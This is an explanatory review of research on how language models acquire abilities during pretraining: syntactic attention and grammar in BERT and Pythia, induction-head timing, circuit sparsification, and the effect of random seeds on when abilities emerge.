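Suppose an attention head's weights for "ugly" are 0.6 with "nests", 0.2 with "builds" and 0.1 with "bird". Its guess is "nests", the word with the largest weight, which is correct. The share of correct guesses is the unlabelled attachment score, or parse score for short. This measure is generous because it uses the correct parse to choose the attention head for each word.

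The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is almost identical but wrong, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". For each sentence, they hid one token at a time and added up the log probabilities BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total, so guessing scores 0.50.

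### Two onsets within one drop in the loss

Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three different seeds on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each training step used 256 passages of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps covered about 13 billion tokens. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

The parse score shot up as this drop began and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score rose sharply soon afterwards. The researchers call the first change the structure onset and the second the capabilities onset. They date each onset by finding the step t at which the curve f accelerates most:

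[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If a score goes from 0.50 to 0.51 and then to 0.60 at evenly spaced checkpoints, the acceleration at the middle checkpoint is 0.09 − 0.01, or 0.08. Like the definition of a breakthrough that Kangaslahti and colleagues used, this formula gives a date for a jump even when the curve is gradual, so the evidence that a jump happened is the shape of the curves.

Both jumps remained under continuous metrics. For SAS, the researchers measured the average attention weight between linked words, regardless of whether it was the highest. For BLiMP, they measured the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's total probability. They also plotted the curves against the distance the weights had moved, in case the optimiser had suddenly started taking larger steps, and the jumps were still there.

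Performance also rose suddenly at the structure onset on most of the tests in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Each model is trained briefly for a test before being evaluated on it. Several tasks also improved together in Lubana and colleagues' artificial language, soon after the network learned a structure that the tasks shared. But BERT's performance on some types of BLiMP pair got worse at the structure onset before it improved.

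The evidence for the order of the two onsets comes only from these three runs. Chen and colleagues also examined five public copies of BERT with saved checkpoints. By step 20,000, the parse score in these copies had levelled off and most of the BLiMP gain had happened, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show which came first.

Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models in which SAS also appears abruptly as the dataset grows. The four most common types of link in newspaper text appeared at the same dataset size. If BERT learned each type independently, the more common ones should have needed less data. The shared threshold suggests that BERT learns them together, although a test with rarer types would be more convincing.

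### Weakening and strengthening syntactic attention

To test whether grammatical ability depends on SAS, Chen and colleagues added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that changes what training rewards:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ·Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is the ordinary masked-word loss, and the sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser links. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from the first word to the second in any head in the network, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. Because γ uses the largest weight across all heads, moving the attention to another head doesn't avoid the penalty.

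If the two strongest weights for a pair are 0.7 and 0.2, γ is 0.9. With λ = 0.001, this pair adds only 0.0009 to the loss, but a passage of 512 tokens contains hundreds of such pairs.

The table gives the averages over three seeds. Lower is better for the loss, and higher is better for BLiMP and GLUE.

| Training | Steps | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
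| SAS promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| SAS suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Normal | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| SAS promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SAS suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

When the researchers suppressed SAS throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible and the BLiMP score was lower. The suppressed models still scored better than guessing, but their advantage over guessing was about 70 per cent of the normal models' at 100,000 steps and about half at 300,000 steps.

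Promoting SAS left the BLiMP score unchanged at 100,000 steps but made BERT much worse at predicting words. Its loss was 2.39 instead of 1.77, which means that the typical probability it gave the hidden token was 9 per cent instead of 17 per cent. The promoted models also had an advantage on grammar, because the reward gave them information from a parser, which BERT normally doesn't get.

SAS seems to compete with another way of predicting words. In models with SAS suppressed, the loss began to drop at around step 6,000, much earlier than normal, and these models briefly outperformed normal ones. Chen and colleagues think they were learning to use more distant words, because their predictions improved first on tests with long stretches of context and they attended less to the nearest words than normal models did.

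The researchers therefore tried suppressing SAS only at the start of training. Ending the suppression after 3,000 steps made the structure onset earlier and larger, and slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps. They chose 3,000 because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, which exaggerates the benefit a little, and the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

Suppressing SAS for longer was harmful. Models did worst on every measure if the penalty ended around step 6,000, in the middle of the early drop in loss. If the penalty ended well after that, the damage was smaller, but the parse score never made its usual jump. BERT apparently can't go through the early drop first and then acquire SAS in the normal way.

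### Does grammatical ability depend on syntactic attention?

The penalty may damage more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so penalising attention between them also discourages BERT from attending to neighbouring words in general. The suppressed models had a higher loss than normal models at the same step, and a model with a higher loss could be expected to do worse on grammar too.

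Comparing models with similar loss partly answers this objection. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had a loss of 1.76 and a GLUE score of 0.73, almost the same as normal models after 100,000 steps. But their BLiMP score was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the normal models, so the lasting damage was mostly to grammar. The BLiMP difference is only a little more than twice its combined standard error, with three seeds for each type of model.

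Attention to neighbouring words could still be the cause, since it helps with many BLiMP pairs. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but have no grammatical link. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may affect a pattern closely related to SAS instead of SAS itself.

Across 25 finished copies of BERT trained with different seeds, the parse score was unrelated to either the BLiMP score or the loss, which doesn't support a simple link between the internal structure and grammatical ability. The researchers report R² values of −317 and −2,821, which an ordinary line of best fit can't produce, so their scatter plots are better evidence than these numbers.

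A threshold could explain why SAS matters during training even though the amount of SAS in finished models doesn't predict which is best. If BERT needs only a certain amount of SAS to start learning grammar, and all 25 models had passed that point, further differences might not matter. The models with promoted SAS fit this explanation, because their capabilities onset came before their parse score had levelled off.

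When the researchers suppressed SAS for different periods, the structure onset moved, and the capabilities onset moved too, still coming after it. This is the best evidence that the capabilities onset depends on the structure onset, and it makes it likely that SAS, or something close to it, helps BERT learn grammar. Their stronger claim, that SAS is necessary for complex grammar, goes too far for the overall BLiMP score, since models without SAS still did much better than guessing.

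### Left-to-right models and human reading

Unlike BERT, most current language models predict each word using only the words before it. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the same sequence of events in three Pythia models and in GPT-2 models with up to two layers.

In Pythia, the parse score jumped at about 512 million tokens and the BLiMP score began to rise steeply straight afterwards, the same order that Chen and colleagues found in BERT. In the GPT-2 models, the BLiMP score was already rising at about 4 million tokens. It stopped rising between 32 and 64 million tokens, when the specialised heads appeared, and then rose again. Some grammatical ability therefore came before the structure, perhaps because simple patterns of neighbouring words are enough to get the easier BLiMP pairs right.

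Aoyama and Wilcox also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty on SAS, at two strengths. Both penalties lowered BLiMP scores compared with normal training, and the stronger one lowered them more. This supports a causal link in left-to-right models too, though here again the penalty may affect more than SAS.

They mainly wanted to know why language models become worse at predicting how people read as training continues. People usually spend longer on unexpected words. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is a language model's loss on that word. They tested how much adding surprisal improved predictions of reading times made from word length and frequency. Earlier work had found that this improvement peaks after about 2 billion tokens of training and then shrinks, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

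Aoyama and Wilcox found that the peak occurred near the point where specialised heads appeared, whether they dated that point by SAS or by induction heads. Changing the number of passages per training step moved both events together. This held for three of the four collections of reading times, and the fourth has known data errors.

Suppressing SAS generally improved the fit to human reading by the end of training, but the fit still declined in many cases. Switching off individual heads had no reliable effect. If the heads caused the decline, removing them should have improved the fit, so the researchers suspect that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards. They call their evidence on the cause "somewhat inconclusive". Even so, a model's grammar can improve without its predictions becoming more humanlike.

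### Familiar phrases first, new ones later

A rising BLiMP score can mean that a model has learned a rule or that it has seen more of the tested phrases. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by searching the training text. For each sentence pair, they found the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as familiar if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the text the model was trained on.

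They trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. For five types of grammatical contrast, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80 per cent accuracy on familiar pairs 100 to 900 steps before it reached the same accuracy on unfamiliar pairs. A sixth suitable type showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays.

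Familiar phrases probably also contain more common words, which could itself make those pairs easier. The random splits don't control for this. A fairer test would compare familiar and unfamiliar phrases made of equally common words.

The gains were also less sudden than they look when measured by accuracy. The table follows one type of sentence pair, in which a noun must agree with "this" or a similar word. The margin is the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, so the model is right when the margin is above zero.

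| Training step | Training loss | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.78 | −2.34 | 17% |
| 300 | 6.12 | −1.61 | 28% |
| 400 | 5.59 | −0.82 | 44% |
| 500 | 5.44 | +0.23 | 70% |
| 600 | 4.91 | +0.57 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 4.00 | +3.12 | 90% |

Accuracy rises most quickly as the average margin crosses zero, while the margin rises fairly steadily from step 200 to step 500. Muckatira and colleagues point out that both measures improve over the same period, so the threshold doesn't create the gain, although it does make the gain look steeper.

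Attention changed too. For each type of contrast, the researchers compared step 100 with the step at which unfamiliar pairs reached 80 per cent. In the head that changed most, the weight on the word that determines the right form rose by between 0.35 and about 0.8. Different types relied on different heads. This comparison covers only the start and end of the gain, so it can't show whether attention changed first, and it neither supports nor contradicts the order Chen and colleagues found.

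Some grammatical structures develop gradually even though several constructions share them. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) studied sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked". "Who" stands for the person the teacher liked, so the sentence can end after "liked", whereas "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs another word. They copied the model's internal activity from one sentence into the other and measured how much the predicted next word changed.

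In the finished 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same few attention heads carried this information in seven different constructions. Their effect grew steadily over the checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. It was close to its final strength by step 4,000 for questions like the one above, but was still growing after step 10,000 for a construction about 15 times rarer, as in "Who the dancer is listening to is ...". So the two constructions didn't improve together even though they shared a mechanism, and frequency still affected when each improved, as the independent-skills model predicts. The method measures the mechanism by its effect on predictions, so it can't detect a structure before it has such an effect.

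### A circuit that shrinks after the ability arrives

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed a single grammatical rule through training in much more detail. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". They tested ten runs of Pythia with 410 million parameters and one run with 1 billion. A model passed only if it preferred the right verb in both the singular and the plural version of a sentence.

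Up to step 512, every model scored below 2 per cent. They tended to choose singular verbs whatever the subject, so they got one sentence in each pair right but almost never both. By step 2,000, just over 1 per cent of the way through training, the median score of the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent. Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, so the jump in parse score that Aoyama and Wilcox found at 512 million tokens came at around step 250. Specialised attention therefore appeared before reliable agreement in these models. Nobody has tested whether preventing specialised attention would delay agreement.

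Yao and colleagues then looked for the circuit, the set of neurons and attention heads that produces the behaviour. They tested groups of neurons in two ways:

- **Necessity:** replace the neurons' activity with its average, and measure how much of the preference for the right verb disappears.
- **Sufficiency:** replace it with the activity from the sentence whose subject has the other number, and measure how far the preference moves towards the other verb.

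They counted how many neurons at the subject word were enough to reach 50 per cent on both tests. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 31 by the end. The circuit shrank without any gain in accuracy, which was 99.0 per cent at step 2,000 and 94.8 per cent at the end.

The circuit also moved during training. At first, two attention heads in the last layer carried most of the information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. Many of the same neurons were still used, but they now worked through the new head. In six of the ten smaller models, the most important head at the end of training differed from the one at step 2,000.

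By the end, 18 neurons and one head accounted for most of the effect in the larger model. Replacing their activity with its average removed 78 per cent of the preference for the right verb, and swapping in activity from the other sentence moved the preference 83 per cent of the way. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia and other sentence structures. The researchers chose some of its parts by hand, and other parts of the model also carry information about agreement.

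Two of the smaller models had sudden increases in loss late in training. In both, the number of neurons needed to make verbs agree rose again, and the new set included almost none of the earlier ones. One model kept this ability, while the other lost much of it and had to relearn it. A model can therefore replace most of the neurons behind a grammatical ability without losing it.

These results don't show whether the first, diffuse circuit formed before the model learned agreement. The tests measure how much each neuron and head affects the choice of verb, so they are unreliable before the model has a clear preference. The results do show that the compact circuit in the finished model formed long after the sudden gain. Researchers who examined only the finished model could easily attribute the gain to a head that contributed little to it.

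## Attention patterns and random seeds: why the same model gains an ability early, late or never

BERT's loss dropped at about the same point in all three of Chen and colleagues' runs, but other abilities emerge less reliably. Among models with the same design, size and training text, one may gain an ability early in training, another late and a third never. Studies that repeat training with many random seeds show how common this is, and they trace some of the delay to attention patterns that are hard to learn.

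### How an induction head works

Copying whatever followed the current token earlier in the text normally takes two attention heads, a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. Suppose a model reads K 7 Q 2 K and should predict 7 next. The previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of the 7 carries the information "after K". At the final K, the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of 7.

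Olsson and colleagues described this mechanism in language models in 2022. Switching off an induction head in a trained model shows only that the model relies on it by the end of training, as Barez and colleagues explain. Olsson and colleagues therefore also made the mechanism easier to form, by building the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation so that a single layer was enough.

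### Scores that fall into two clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies of each network size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the copies did either well or badly, with few in between.

If, for example, a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed run scores zero, a curve drawn from one run per model size can jump even when the chance of success rises steadily with size.

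| Parameters | Chance of success | First set of runs | Second set of runs | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 20 million | 30% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 40 million | 50% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 80 million | 70% | 90% | 0% | 63% |
| 160 million | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A researcher with the first set would report a sudden gain at 40 million parameters, and one with the second set would report it at 160 million. With these chances, 57 per cent of such curves contain a single clean jump, and most of the rest go up and down. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces in a small network aren't meaningfully related to those it produces in a large one.

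The addition results followed this pattern. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent mostly rose gradually. The exception was that no network could handle the longer sums until it had three layers, or two heads per layer, when a group of highly successful runs appeared at once. Rosie Zhao and colleagues take this size as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at a larger size, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

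Larger networks can also look worse because a smaller share of their runs succeeds. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider, even though the average score of the successful runs kept improving.

To test larger models with less compute, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, some stayed near zero and others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, every copy scored around that level or higher. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model,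 10 per cent questions was enough for every copy to do so. The low-scoring and higher-scoring copies therefore differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format, which is much easier than learning the subjects.

As with addition, the clusters also appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on the MMLU questions. But the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 copies had only one peak, so a model can have a normal training loss and still lack the ability.

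In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is correct English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule to all the test sentences, but some applied the wrong one every time. The average success rate over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent once a tenth of the accompanying statements had a structure that favours the correct rule. The chance of success can therefore change abruptly, and only repeated runs can show whether it does.

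### Finding the point of emergence in Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), looked at when each run gains an ability. They used ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and four kinds of prompt:

- **Copying:** finish the second copy of a string.
- **Repetition:** complete a word that appeared earlier, such as "atten-" with "tion".
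- **Pattern completion:** give the next number in a numbered list.
- **Indirect object:** choose the right name, "Mary" rather than "John", from a sentence that contains both.

They counted an ability as present when the correct token was the model's most likely next token. If a run passed at the final checkpoint, they searched for the first checkpoint at which it passed. They checked that models did not lose an ability after gaining it, which let them halve the search range after each test instead of testing all 154 checkpoints. If a model failed at step 20,000 and passed at step 21,000, they recorded step 20,500.

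Some of the smaller models never succeeded on the copying prompt, while all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The successful runs first succeeded at widely different times, though larger models did so earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, but the wide spacing of the Pythia checkpoints may make the rise look steeper than it was.

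The researchers based each result on a single prompt because a model can learn to handle different prompts for the same task at different times. When they used several copying prompts, only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter runs solved all of them, so a model that solves one prompt may have only partly learned the skill.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it:

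1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is the set of weights that determines where the head looks.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They repeated this for every head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together.

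They left out heads whose only change was to put more attention on the first token. The 16 patterns recovered most of the missing performance. On the copying prompt, two of the heads had changed from spreading attention almost evenly to following clear previous-token and copying patterns.

The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens. This supports the claim that learning the attention patterns was the bottleneck. However, in three of the four tasks the answer is in the prompt, so an attention pattern that points to it supplies much of the solution. The heads were also chosen by their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery might be weaker on a new one.

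The heads were only partly the same from prompt to prompt. In the seven 410-million-parameter runs that solved every copying prompt, any two prompts had about six of the 16 heads in common on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from two to ten heads across runs, so some models had something close to a general copying mechanism and others apparently had much less of one.

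### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built two tasks where they did.

In the linear-map task, the input is a row of random bits and each output bit is the parity of a fixed set of input bits, so the model has to solve many sparse parity problems at once. With 16 bits and three relevant inputs for each output, a one-layer transformer's loss fell in separate jumps. In the jump examined most closely, two attention heads together learned to attend to the right inputs for one output bit. All the output bits are equally common and equally hard, so the independent-skills model does not predict that any one of them will be learned first. The order and timing in which they were learned varied with the random seed.

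Calculating the parity was easy for the network compared with learning which inputs to attend to. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. When eight of the 16 bits were relevant, it finished in under 1,000 steps with the bonus but made almost no progress in 10,000 without it.

Patterns that used about half the inputs were the hardest to learn. The network could learn any pattern in a row of eight bits, but with 32 bits it rarely learned anything in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns roughly explains the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32, but only one way to choose them all.

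The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change together. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The model saw 16 successive rows and had to work out which of 256 tables applied. The attention pattern is simple, because the model always needs the same three cells of the previous row, but it took longer to find as the rows got longer. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Part of the delay may be because each training step contained a fixed number of tokens, so longer rows also meant fewer examples per step. With a bonus for the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Changing the number of tables usually did not affect the plateau.

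More attention heads helped in both tasks. On the linear map, even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned quickly. The researchers suggest that each head learns separately, so having more heads raises the chance that one learns a useful pattern. This would explain why larger Pythia models gain abilities earlier and more reliably, but it remains a hypothesis. Size alone is not enough, since extra layers made the linear map harder to learn.

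### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads are much more punctual than the abilities above. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured them with random sequences repeated twice. A head's score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. They took the point where the best head's score began to climb and fitted this formula:

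steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of passages per training step, and C is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should start to form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia, which uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. Doubling B reduces the steps needed before the heads start to form by 23 per cent but increases the tokens needed by 55 per cent.

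Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect. The wide range of the data makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but the formula still predicts timing from settings known before training begins. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six set-ups with three seeds each, and the timing varied little between seeds.

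The training data determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the frequencies of word pairs, varying how often tokens repeated and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. According to the boundary they fitted, if half of all tokens were repeats, the heads formed only when the same token followed at least about 20 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were repeats, that threshold rose to about 89 per cent. When they trained models on ordinary text in passages of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

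Longer passages made induction heads form in fewer steps, but longer rows delayed learning in the cellular-automaton task. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer passages of natural text contain more repeated pairs and more tokens per step, which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right earlier token.

No burst of data seems to trigger the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the examples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly over training. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in the window where the heads normally form.

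Even when we can predict when an ability will appear, we may not be able to predict where in the network it will form. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three models trained from scratch with different seeds had strong induction heads at 12 positions in total, and no two models shared a position. When training started from the same network, already trained on English, most of the positions were the same across models.

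### One attention change, sharp in one model and gradual in two

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. The study covers ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Induction heads present by | Share of heads that are attention sinks |
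|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 11% at 6 billion, 46% at 80 billion, 58% at 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 0% at 52 billion, 7% at 117 billion, 70% at 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 4% at 20 billion, 42% at 104 billion, 70% at 838 billion |

In OLMo and OLMoE, half the heads became sinks only after 11 to 21 times as many tokens as the induction heads had needed. Xu calls the change sharp in OLMo and gradual in the other two. OLMo and OLMoE had the same training data, so Xu attributes the difference to their designs. But there is only one run of each model, so the seed could also be responsible. OLMo's sharp rise happened between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, a gap about half as long as Pythia's training run.

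The individual induction heads also changed. Of the heads in each model that passed Xu's test either when the mechanism first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had almost completely lost the pattern by the end.

### Why single tokens seem to be learned on schedule

Random timing appears to conflict with the token-level evidence, such as the loss drops that Wang and colleagues found at nearly the same points in three runs. In the most thorough comparison, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models with different seeds and data orders and tracked the loss on a million tokens. The times at which different runs learned the same tokens had an average correlation of 0.84. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another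 run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens.

The second figure is weaker evidence about timing than it seems. Tokens also differ greatly in how predictable they eventually become, so two curves can be close only because they end at the same height.

Model size cannot explain the conflict either. Chang and colleagues used models with 124 million parameters, well within the range that Baherwani and colleagues studied. The more important difference is what counts as learned:

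| Study | What researchers measured | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | When a token's loss falls halfway from chance to its minimum | High |
| Aoyama and colleagues | When the best induction head starts to form | High |
| Baherwani and colleagues | When the right token becomes the most likely one for a chosen prompt | Low, and some runs never succeed |
| Rosie Zhao and colleagues | Final scores, often on problems unlike those in training | Two clusters at some sizes |

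With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. If the loss on a token eventually falls to 3 bits, Chang and colleagues count the token as learned at 9.3 bits, halfway between the two, when the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 630. A model can often reach that threshold by learning which words are common, long before it ranks the token as the most likely.

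Models do learn such statistics in a regular order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three things accounted for up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions for individual words: the word's frequency, its probability after the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning was to the context. These regularities affect almost every sentence, so every training run provides many examples of them. Chang and colleagues also found that the learning curves of frequent tokens varied less between runs. Copying a long string or picking out an indirect object probably affects far fewer tokens, so chance can have more influence on how a model learns these abilities.

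Pythia models of the same size trained with different random seeds reach similar average benchmark accuracy but often answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released the extra seeds that Baherwani and colleagues later used, found that the main phases of training also came at similar times across seeds. But agreement on individual answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the answers to a four-option test are evenly spread, two runs with that level of agreement give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

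The results thus conflict mostly because they come from measuring different things, though nobody has shown this directly. A good test would apply both definitions of learning to tokens in ordinary text that require copying, using the same ten runs.

The cause of the random timing is also uncertain. Baherwani and colleagues attribute it to the starting weights, but the Pythia seeds also change the order and grouping of the training text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two in models with 160 million parameters. The influence of different kinds of training text followed almost the same course when only the starting weights changed, and varied somewhat more when the data order changed. But Allen-Zhu found large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models even with a fixed data order. Either source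 may matter, depending on the ability.

### What a few runs can show about scale

Published scaling curves usually contain one training run per size. If that run fails, we know that this model lacks the ability, but not that models of its size cannot learn it. Even if all three of three runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ten successes out of ten rule out only success rates below about 74 per cent.

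This weakens claims about exact thresholds, such as the claim that arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and 68 billion in LaMDA. Part of the gap could be luck, although the two families also differ in other ways. Luck matters most near the threshold, because almost every run succeeds far above it and none succeeds below the minimum capacity.

Some gains are still sudden when averaged over several training runs. Catteau and colleagues averaged five BERT runs at each dataset size, and syntactic attention still appeared over a narrow range of sizes. If an average over many seeds rises suddenly, the chance of success, the quality of the successful runs, or both must have changed suddenly. Rosie Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting these two quantities separately when extrapolating to larger models. Estimating the chance of success requires repeated runs, which take too much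 compute for the largest models. Their method of replacing a trained model's last layers takes less compute, but it tests how reliably a model relearns an ability, which may be easier than learning it from scratch.
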